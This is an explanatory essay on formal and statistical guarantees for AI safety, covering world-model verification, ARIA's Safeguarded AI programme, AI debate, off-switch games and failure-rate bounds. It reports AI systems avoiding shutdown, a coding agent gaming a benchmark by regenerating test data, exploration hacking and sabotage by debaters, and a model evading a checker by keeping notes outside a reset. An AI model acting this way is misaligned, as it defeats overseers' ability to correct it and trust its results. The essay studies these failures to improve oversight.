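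### When the world model is slightly wrong

Every world model leaves something out, and Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple calculation of what this costs. Suppose a verifier has proved a policy safe for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step. The model gets the first step right with probability at least 1 − e, the first two with probability at least (1 − e)², and all n with probability at least

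(1 − e)^n.

When the model is right at every step the proof applies, so the real system is safe with at least this probability.

If a model is wrong at most once in a thousand steps (e = 0.001), the guarantee over 100 steps is 0.999^100, or about 90%. Over 10,000 steps it is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.0045%. The hospital's agent would reach 10,000 steps in ten days if it wrote 1,000 orders a day and each order counted as a step. To be 99% sure over those 10,000 orders, the hospital would need a model that is wrong about once in a million steps.

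These figures are lower limits. A wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, so the patients may well be fine, but by the tenth day the proof gives the hospital almost no reason to think so. The formula also assumes that e limits the chance of an error at each step given that none has occurred before. If the hospital knows only the error rate of each step taken alone, the safe lower limit is 1 − ne. That is still 90% for 100 steps, but for 10,000 it is below zero and guarantees nothing. In practice, e will be an estimate from past data or an expert's judgement, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

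Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. The benefit comes from what people do between periods, because dividing up the time doesn't improve the overall guarantee by itself. A hundred periods of 100 steps, each with a 90.5% guarantee, multiply to the same 0.0045%. The paper also recommends comparing observations with the model while the system runs, and having a trustworthy backup ready to take over. For the child with failing kidneys, the model predicts at most 450 mg after the second dose, but a blood test would show about 540 mg, and the staff could then cancel the third dose.

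*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of language-model agents, found that this kind of monitoring was the only approach already running in commercial products. But monitoring gives guarantees only one or a few steps ahead.

### Biology and human behaviour

Critics doubt that anyone can write down adequate rules for living things. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that with a world model "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone must show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, supports formal verification in general but would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

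The talk's main example is DNA synthesis. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) sets out a plan for building AI that provably meets human requirements. By Hatfield-Dodds's account, the plan would require synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds likens this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody yet knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

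Supporters reply that a model can be sound without being exact. The drug model, for example, only requires each child's r to lie between 0.2 and 0.5. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behaviour the same way, by listing the things each person might do and proving a result that holds for all of them. This is a good answer where the range is narrow. But if the model had to include children with failing kidneys, whose r might be 0.8, the same proof would allow only 120 mg a day, which may be too little to treat a healthy child. And if a nurse might do anything, including giving every dose five times, no useful proof about the patient is possible. Someone has to decide which behaviour to leave out, and the guarantee holds only if that behaviour doesn't occur.

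For DNA, supporters also point to narrower claims, such as the paper's example of a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If "certain" means a fixed list, the synthesiser is much like the hospital's gate and its table, and engineers could probably build it. But the paper also describes an AI that verifies, for any sequence it receives, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set bound. That would require a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection fully applies to it.

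Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that the AI systems people fear most could carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires good predictions. If an AI can predict the world that well, they say, it must be possible to build a good enough world model. But a model that is good enough for planning may not be good enough for verification. An attacker needs only one plan that works and can choose one that avoids whatever is hard to predict, while a verifier must cover everything that could go wrong. The AI's predictions might also come from a network that nobody can audit.

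Supporters of these proofs are more convincing when they point out that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be false. Stating those beliefs in a world model at least lets other people inspect them. Hatfield-Dodds might answer that a written list of threats also allows this and takes less work.

### Missing measurements

A model must also specify the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because this depends on the state of human cells, which nobody can deduce from physical laws. They propose to infer that state from data and to be cautious about whatever remains uncertain. Critics respond that the problem needs more than a footnote, because collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling a real system.

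How serious this is depends on the case. The proof about the child needs only one fact about the start of treatment, that the body holds at most 600 mg. This could be false, for instance if the parents had already given the child tablets at home, but one blood test would check it. There is no equivalent test for a new virus, because nobody knows which measurements of the human body would be enough.

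### Defining harm

Harm is harder to specify than the 600 mg limit. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the specification would require a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but that would require a reliable way to find out what it believes.

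The appendix offers a general definition of harm, based on earlier work on causation. Each outcome has a value between 0 and 1, and a chosen default value represents what would normally happen. An action causes harm if the outcome is worse than the default and some other action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a patient with a severe infection would have an outcome of 0.3 without treatment. The agent orders an antibiotic that saves the patient's life but damages their hearing, for an outcome of 0.7. A different antibiotic would have led to 0.9. If the default is no treatment, the order did no harm, because 0.7 is better than 0.3. If the default is good ordinary care, at 0.8, the same order harmed the patient. The mathematics works with either default, so somebody still has to choose one. The paper calls the definition a starting point and describes applying it in a complex world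 model as "to put it mildly, a challenge".

One reply is to specify something narrower that correlates with harm, such as the amount of drug in the body. The paper itself warns that such substitutes can fail when an AI optimises for them. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a program for storing data. The agent's version ran six times faster and passed every correctness test. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program recreated each value on request instead of storing it. The requirements did not state that the program must store what its users give it, and the researchers admit they hadn't thought to write this down.

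The requirement gap, as Krentsel and colleagues call it, is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Their model gap is the difference between the modelled world and the real one. A sound proof closes neither gap. In their view, nobody can generally certify that the requirement gap is closed, because people often discover what they want only when they see a system do something else.

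Supporters hope that AI will help write specifications, but the evidence for this is weaker than for proofs. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Software could read 96.1% of the results and solve 94.4% of them, but only 24.8% meant the same as the original description. Current models are much more capable and probably do better, but a verifier would not catch whatever mistakes remain. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found the same pattern across its studies and warns of false assurance.

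### The lack of a demonstration

When the proposal appeared, critics pointed out that no drone on the market came with a proof that it would never hurt anyone, and no synthesis machine came with a proof that it could not make smallpox. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money, so their absence suggested that they were very hard to produce.

Dalrymple and colleagues cite existing work on controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars, for which engineers built world models by hand. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. After engineers developed better theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory over trial and error, but engineers achieved that low failure rate with estimates and safety margins, not by proving that any particular bridge would stand.

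The best demonstration on a real vehicle came from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its verified software withstood determined attacks on several vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board. The proofs covered the software but did not extend to the helicopter's flight.

Critics accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, but doubted that it would help with world models and specifications in time to matter. Proofs have since become much easier to produce. Verifying the seL4 operating-system core, which has about 9,300 lines of code, took roughly 27 person-years. By 2025, ordinary language models could write programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny and 27% of those in Lean, on a benchmark of 12,504 specifications. The critics' doubts about world models and specifications have held up so far. *Toward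 Safe LLM Agents*, published in August 2026, found no approach that was sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the intended meaning while leaving the agent useful.

### Two senses of "guarantee"

Some critics say that advocates of guaranteed safe AI use the word "guarantee" inconsistently. According to these critics, advocates mean something that would hold against a superhuman adversary when they argue that such AI is important, but they use the word for much weaker claims about simple, well-understood systems when they argue that it is feasible.

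In *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark wants "provable" to mean that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, and contrasts this with merely persuading a judge. Tegmark and Omohundro call proof "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work). But both also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which accepts probability bounds and asymptotic guarantees. Its easiest examples are computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and chips that work only in permitted places. Supporters have since conceded that the approach suits power grids and supply chains better than chatbots, because ordinary language is too open-ended to specify.

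The 2024 paper is more careful than the charge implies. It presents the approach as one part of a portfolio and says there may be other routes to strong guarantees. But it argues that the approach is important because tests can miss rare failures, or failures that an AI deliberately hides. An asymptotic guarantee leaves the same gap whenever the computation stops, and a bound that relies on a guessed error rate can miss the same failures. Only a strong verifier combined with an accurate world model would close the gap, and so far people have combined them only in narrow settings. Those guarantees are useful, but they don't show that anyone can contain a system more intelligent than its designers.

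### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The main attempt to build such a system has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's first author, was its founding director. ARIA's original thesis, published in early 2024, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. The programme aimed to demonstrate this in at least one narrow domain and build consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through gatekeepers.

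In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a plan to give £18 million to a non-profit that would develop the machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA later also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This matters for the original plan because a gatekeeper offers no protection from an AI that anyone can run without one.

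Nora Ammann then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, appeared in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to tools that help AI agents build and check mathematical models, describes a timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely, and makes cybersecurity the first application. Hatfield-Dodds had said that using formal methods for software that AI writes and verifies was worthwhile, but no substitute for other work on AI safety.

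The thesis also notes that when proofs become easy to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Even if an AI can produce in minutes a proof that once took experts years, and a small checker can confirm it, people still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they need and whether its conditions hold. Krentsel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about programming in general, that as code becomes easier to write, the scarce resources are human judgement and realistic testing.

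ARIA put this into practice in a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call document, rules out any project whose assurance claim is "vague, inflated, or poorly scoped". It acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, the list of expected attacks may leave some out, and the trusted base may fail in use. Teams therefore work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for an independent red team to try to break it, and one week for review.

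Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because attacks through code alone arrive as data, and engineers can in principle describe every way a program might respond. The call excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit misconfigured systems or tamper with suppliers. It estimates that attacks through code alone account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of that cost in place.

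ARIA's programme changed direction because AI advanced quickly and politics did not. Nobody had tried the full gatekeeper and failed, so the change doesn't show that the critics were right about world models. But it leaves open their main question, whether the approach works for complex physical systems. Some earlier projects continue, including one that models pharmaceutical supply chains, and the thesis lists energy and medical devices as later possibilities. For models in fields such as epidemiology, the thesis suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness. This is a much weaker property, since a consistent model can still be wrong. In early December 2026, ARIA had not yet named the cybersecurity teams it would fund. The programme ends in late 2027.

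### What "no patient is harmed" would require

If the hospital now asks for a guarantee that no patient is harmed, a model of orders is no longer enough. For a medical agent, Dalrymple and colleagues list models of the human body and of the environmental factors that affect disease. The hospital would also need to describe what nurses do with an order, which other drugs a patient is taking, and how illness changes the body during treatment.

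Too little treatment can also cause harm. An agent that never ordered anything would satisfy the 600 mg specification, and a gate that blocks a dangerous order may leave a sick child without medicine. In one experiment in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a verifier stopped most of an agent's unsafe actions, but the agent still did not reliably complete its tasks safely.

Suppose the child also needs at least 100 mg in the body at all times once treatment begins. If r is 0.2, the amount left just before each dose settles at a quarter of the daily dose, so the dose must be at least 400 mg. If r is 0.5, the amount just after each dose approaches twice the daily dose, so the dose must be at most 300 mg. No dose meets both limits, so no fixed daily dose is safe for every child the model covers.

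The hospital could get around this by measuring how quickly each child clears the drug. For children whose r is between 0.4 and 0.5, a daily dose of 300 mg meets both requirements from the first day, as long as they start with none of the drug in their bodies. The hospital would then have a real guarantee about patients, but only for one drug and only for children whose kidneys it has tested and whose condition stays the same.

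## Theorems about training in the limit

The hospital's third supplier offered a theorem that its agent's overdose rate approaches zero as training continues indefinitely. The theorem would be true whether the rate after n training cases were 1/√n or 1/log₁₀ n, since both approach zero. After a million cases, the first rate would be 0.1% and the second about 17%. The second would take 10^100 cases to fall to 1%.

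These theorems show that an idealised learner or game has some good property if the players play optimally, the data never runs out, or the learner's starting beliefs include the truth. Unlike the proof about the hospital's gate, which covers the program the hospital runs, a limit theorem covers a training method. The network the hospital receives has had only a finite amount of training.

Researchers pursue these theorems anyway because they bear on how to train a system on questions whose answers people can't check, a problem that testing can't solve.

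### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems should debate a question in front of a weaker judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One system writes the change and the other reviews it for faults. The reviewer disputes the output of one function, then a single step inside it, and the two end up disagreeing about which version of a library the company uses. A person can check that without reading the rest of the code.

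The 2018 theorem concerns a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning that the judge's work can grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If both debaters play optimally, this judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. A false answer must depend on at least one false step. The honest debater points to that step, then to a false step within it, and so on until the step is small enough for the judge to check.

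The guarantee for debate assumes that the honest debater can always find the false step. Suppose the question is whether 8,051 is prime. The dishonest debater says yes, splits the possible factors from 2 to 89 into eight ranges, and claims that none contains a factor. The honest debater challenges the range from 79 to 89, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. But if the number is the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, a quick test will show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. Both debaters know that one of the eight claims is false, but neither knows which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments arose naturally in experiments with human debaters.

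In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a version called doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing. According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), the honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For the program, that argument would be documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance.

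Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 version, is meant to keep debates short. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and the process repeats on that subclaim. If she gets the direction of Bob's error right, she earns a reward proportional to its size. Human judgement settles the last round, which carries the largest reward.

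In the prime-number example, suppose both debaters can only guess which range contains a factor. Bob gives each of the eight ranges a 7 in 8 chance of containing none. Alice will probably pick a range that has none, so Bob is off by only 12.5 percentage points. If she splits that range into eight again, he is off by about 1.6 points. Alice therefore gains very little from a flawed argument when she can't locate the flaw either.

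The theorem's two main conditions are that Alice can answer every subclaim in her own argument and that the argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρe, for some fixed number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4 for the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. For an argument that needs all eight of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 8, because eight separate 1% chances of error can add up to 8%. The protocol saves the most work when ρ is well below the number of subclaims, so it suits weighing evidence better than long chains of deduction. If every argument Alice could make for a true answer is unstable, the protocol rejects that answer, which is safe but unhelpful.

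At equilibrium, where neither debater can gain much by changing strategy, Alice's answers are correct with probability above 1 − 5ε. For this to hold, each condition may fail on at most a fraction

ε/ρ^(d+1)

of questions, where d measures the depth of the debate. To guarantee 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and d = 5, that fraction is 0.01/4,096, or about 2.4 in a million. The debaters must also come within about 2.4 millionths of the best reward available to them, on a scale where the final round is worth at most 1. Nobody knows how to confirm that a trained network has come that close. Bob's computing costs also grow with q·2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 134 million for eight.

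An earlier preprint of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers, who then joined as co-authors, found and fixed the error. Such errors are ordinary in mathematics, but they are a reason to want machine-checked proofs for theorems that a safety argument will rely on.

Debate also requires one of the two systems to argue for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement for answers that a small share of wrong judgements cannot change. A single AI submits its answer along with all the human judgements on which the answer depends. If altering 10% of the judgements could never change the correct answer, then more than 10% of the judgements submitted with a false answer must be false. Someone who checks 44 of them at random would miss every false one less than 1% of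 the time. Before each question, the checker resets the AI to its state just after it worked out the judgements, so it can't adapt its replies to the other questions. The guarantee fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere the reset doesn't reach.

In a test that used a small image classifier in place of the human judge, the checker queried the classifier a median of about 76 times, while a direct calculation would have needed up to 67 million queries. The theorem defines the judge's answers as correct, so it does not protect against the mistakes real judges make.

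### Consulting every plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that holds many theories of the world. The learner starts with a prior, which gives each theory a weight, and adjusts the weights as data arrives. It judges an action by the highest estimate of harm from any theory that is still plausible, because averaging the estimates can hide a danger that only an unlikely theory predicts.

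A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. Suppose the hospital's learner gives 90% weight to the theory that a child has healthy kidneys, 9% to slightly weak kidneys and 1% to failing kidneys. Under these theories, the next dose has a 0%, 5% and 100% chance of causing harm, respectively. The weighted average is 1.45%. If α is 0.05, the theory of failing kidneys is not plausible, and the learner reports 5%. Lowering α to 0.005 makes that theory plausible, so the learner reports 100% and withholds the dose.

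The theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

P(harm under the true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm) under any plausible theory,

provided that α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory. If the prior gives the true theory no weight, no value of α is small enough, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Nobody can confirm from the data that the list of theories includes the true one.

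This version holds from the first observation, though it requires exact Bayesian calculations that are impractical for any large set of theories. A second version is a limit theorem. If the data are independent samples from a fixed source, the learner can eventually rely on the one theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes.

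Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a toy problem with 1,024 equally weighted theories. For 95% confidence, α would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. In each episode, an agent chose among ten options up to 25 times, and the episode ended in an "explosion" if a reward went above a threshold. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α close to zero prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action. With a large α, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing harm. With intermediate values of α, it performed about as well as the simple average, which has no such guarantee. A realistic learner would need far more than 1,024 theories, so the true one would probably start with less weight and the guardrail would have to be even more cautious.

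### "Provably beneficial" agents

In an assistance game, an agent tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether such an agent would let the person switch it off.

Suppose the hospital's agent is considering an order that it believes has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the patient and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Placing the order without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent asks a doctor who always knows whether an order is good, the doctor will approve the order if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The agent therefore does best by leaving the doctor in control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives,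 and is strictly better if the agent thinks its action could turn out either good or bad.

If the doctor makes the wrong choice with probability p, asking is worth 8 − 12p, and the agent does better by going ahead alone when p is above one third. If the agent is 99% sure that the order is good, it does better alone when the doctor errs more than about 2% of the time. The incentive to defer shrinks as the agent grows more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified. Ignoring the person is sometimes right, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool.

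Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, argues that uncertainty about human objectives is crucial to building AI that is "provably beneficial" to humans. A popular account, Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, calls machines that solve the formal problem "guaranteed to be beneficial to us". Both claims hold only if the agent has the right model of the person.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when it doesn't. In one of Carey's games, there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the agent's reward function, so that a possible loss of 50 looks like a gain to the agent. The loss is possible in half of all games, so in 5% of games the agent ignores an instruction to shut down and loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Nobody can gain more than 2 in any game, so the average is negative whatever the human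 does. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction, the human can average 0.9, but only if the agent has no way to avoid situations where the instruction works.

A defender could answer that the agent should also be uncertain about its reward function and its model of the person. Carey replies that reasoning about every possible world and every possible set of values is intractable. Designers would have to use approximations, and the error could be in one of those. A shutdown button is meant for cases where the other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the same model they do.

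Other work has found gaps even where the model is right. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that an agent with information the human lacks sometimes avoids shutdown under optimal play, even when the human is perfectly rational. *The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether people have a single utility function for the agent to learn, since some of their values may not be comparable. If no such function exists, being uncertain about which one is correct doesn't help.

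The approach can produce useful assistants. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that helped effectively in Minecraft when there were more than 10^400 possible goals. But *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that usefulness and obedience don't imply each other. An agent could accept every correction and still do more harm than good, or refuse correction and still do more good than harm.

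### From the theorem to a trained network

The most detailed attempt to connect a limit theorem to a real system is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. The paper describes a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. To prevent the agent from sabotaging the research, for instance by faking results, the company trains it with prover-estimator debate.

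The company would have to show that training reached an equilibrium, that answers at equilibrium are mostly correct, that the agent stays as accurate once in use, and that its remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. The debate theorem supports only the claim about correct answers, and only if the judges are good. Random mistakes by the judges should cancel out over many debates, but training will reward the agent for exploiting any consistent bias in their judgments.

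There is little evidence that training would find the equilibrium. Known algorithms can efficiently solve related games if every strategy fits in a table, but a neural network's strategies don't fit in one. A debater might also stop improving because it is holding back. If it never tries a strong counterargument, it never receives a reward for it, so training can't reinforce that argument. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and it can look just like a debater with no better moves.

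Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to hold Alice fixed and keep training Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, she probably wasn't winning because of something Bob had failed to try. But Alice and Bob come from the same model in this design, so Bob might hold back during the extra training too.

In the reviewed experiments, published through 2024, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. The benefit did not carry over to cases where the judge knew as much as the debaters, or nearly as much. Most of the experiments used one reading-comprehension dataset and shallow debates, so they test little of what the theorem assumes.

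Good behaviour in training may also fail to carry over to use. The sketch's remedy is to put every action through debate and continue training throughout deployment, but a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this may not be enough to make an agent honest. The paper describes an agent that reads weather measurements and answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining, which nobody recorded. An agent that reports what it believes earns the same reward as one that reports what its evaluators would conclude, as long as the evaluators are right. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. A method could still work most of the time, or use information from inside the network.

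LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is trying to establish that dangerous outcomes of training are improbable. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system that estimates probabilities and never receives a reward for the consequences of its predictions. Their theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

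The theorem takes only a few lines of algebra to prove, but it is difficult to show that C and R are small. The paper acknowledges that neither is "directly computable in practice". It argues that R should be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In its example, a predictor screens a chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users requires 100 wrong judgements about each user. If 1% of predictors made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. The paper presents this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But in a trained network, one false belief, such as that flattery is harmless, could cause thousands of wrong judgements at once, so the share might be closer to 1%.

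Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but failing to find them wouldn't show that R is small. The theorem also doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Friedl and colleagues write that their impossibility result also applies to LawZero's design. The two papers, both co-written by Francis Rhys Ward, are compatible because the impossibility result rules out certainty, while the theorem allows a small probability of failure.

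Even if every premise held, the debate argument would allow some errors. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that each remaining error is as harmful as the agent can make it. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% are bad, it has ten bad actions, which is enough for sabotage that needs five but not for sabotage that needs 50. An average of 1% could also mean 99 perfect runs followed by one in which every action is bad. The error rate therefore has to stay low within each run, and the sketch relies on frequent retraining to keep it low.

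The researchers concede that the argument fails wherever a few errors can do great harm, and they expect this to be the case for the most dangerous systems. They call the argument "not strong with current techniques" even in the low-stakes case. The hospital's wards are already a high-stakes setting. One fatal overdose in a million orders would hardly change the agent's error rate, and retraining the agent afterwards would not help that patient.

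## Statistical bounds on how often a system fails

The hospital's second supplier tested its agent on a sample of orders, found no overdoses, and calculated how high the true overdose rate could still be. Researchers call this limit a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound. The true failure rate is no higher than the bound, with a chosen level of confidence over the draw of the sample. Unlike the limit theorems, these bounds apply to the trained agent that the hospital would run.

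### Three thousand clean orders

If an agent orders an overdose with probability p each time, and the orders are independent, it gets through n orders without an overdose with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 orders without an overdose, the bound is 0.0998%, or about 1 in 1,000. The 4,602 demands in the reactor example come from the same formula at 99% confidence, which replaces the 3 with 4.6.

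Suppose the supplier's agents write a million orders a day across many hospitals. The clean test doesn't rule out an overdose rate of 0.1%, which would mean about a thousand overdoses a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 orders can't show that. An agent could also pass the test by luck. If a hundred agents with a true rate of 0.1% took it, about five would pass.

The bound depends on how the supplier drew and graded the orders. If the 3,000 orders came from only 300 patients, and overdoses happen because of mistakes in a patient's record, ten orders for one patient provide little more evidence than one. The bound is then closer to 3/300, or 1%. If the graders miss one overdose in five, the original 0.1% bound rises to 0.125%. The bound also applies to later use only if the tested orders resemble those the agent will write then, and the agent behaves in the test as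 it would on the wards. The second condition is doubtful for a model that can recognise a test.

### Samples with some failures

Clopper and Pearson extended the calculation in 1934 to samples that contain failures. For k failures in n trials, their 95% upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer. With k = 0, only the first term remains, and the equation is the one for a clean run. Three overdoses in 3,000 orders give a measured rate of 0.1% and an upper bound of about 0.26%.

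Two papers can report different 95% bounds from the same data. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates both a lower and an upper bound and splits the 5% allowance for error between them. If n trials produce no failures, this raises the upper bound from about 3/n to about 3.7/n.

The formula also holds only if the supplier chose the agent before looking at the test results. A supplier that tests twenty versions and sells the best one has had twenty chances to get a good result by luck. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% among the versions, so that each must pass at 99.75% confidence. Testing 3,000 orders without a failure then supports a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

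Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) used this correction in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* to choose the written instructions for a guardrail, a language model that blocks attacks on another system. They generated twenty candidate instructions, calculated an upper bound on the share of attacks each would miss, and kept those whose bound was below a target of 10%, 20% or 30%. No candidate qualified in four of the twelve settings. A second procedure, which rewrote the instructions in response to earlier results while limiting how much it learned from the test data, found a qualifying candidate in all twelve. Every certified guardrail stayed within its target on fresh data.

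A tester can make sure that the cases are independent by writing a program that generates them. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for this purpose and uses it to show, at 95% confidence, that the small model Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information on prompts drawn from an adversarial set. This high failure rate is a useful warning because an attacker could send such prompts. A low failure rate would be less informative, because it would apply to the prompts that the program generates, and real users might write very different ones.

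### Rates too low to test

In 1993, two papers argued that testing cannot show the very low failure rates engineers want for the most critical software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a target of one failure in a billion hours, which is typical for systems that keep an aircraft flying. By the 3/n formula, supporting that rate at 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years, or 34 years with ten thousand copies running at once.

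Separately written programs sometimes fail on the same inputs, so an engineer can't establish a very low failure rate just by showing that each of three programs fails once in 1,000 hours and multiplying the probabilities. Butler and Finelli pointed out that showing that the programs don't fail together would take as much testing as measuring the low failure rate directly.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how confident an observer should be in a program. Someone with no strong prior opinion who watches it run for t hours without a failure should give it only about an even chance of running for another t hours without one. Evidence of careful engineering can justify more confidence, but they doubted that it could justify a claim thousands of times stronger than the testing supports.

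Language models can get through test cases much faster than an aircraft accumulates flying hours, but each case has to be realistic and someone has to grade the result reliably. To show an overdose rate below 1 in a million, the hospital would need three million graded orders without an overdose. At 1,000 orders a day, that would take about eight years, and by then the supplier would have replaced the model several times.

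Some researchers therefore try to estimate rare failures from smaller samples. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) studied small language models that produce a particular token on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion inputs. Their most successful method was importance sampling, which draws inputs more likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for the altered sampling. If an input is a thousand times as common in the altered sample as in normal use, each failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. Wu and Hilton could check their estimates because the models were small enough to run on billions of inputs.

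Erik Jones and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, measured how likely each of a set of ordinary prompts was to produce a harmful reply. They tracked how the highest of these probabilities rose as they added more prompts, then extrapolated the trend to up to a thousand times more prompts.

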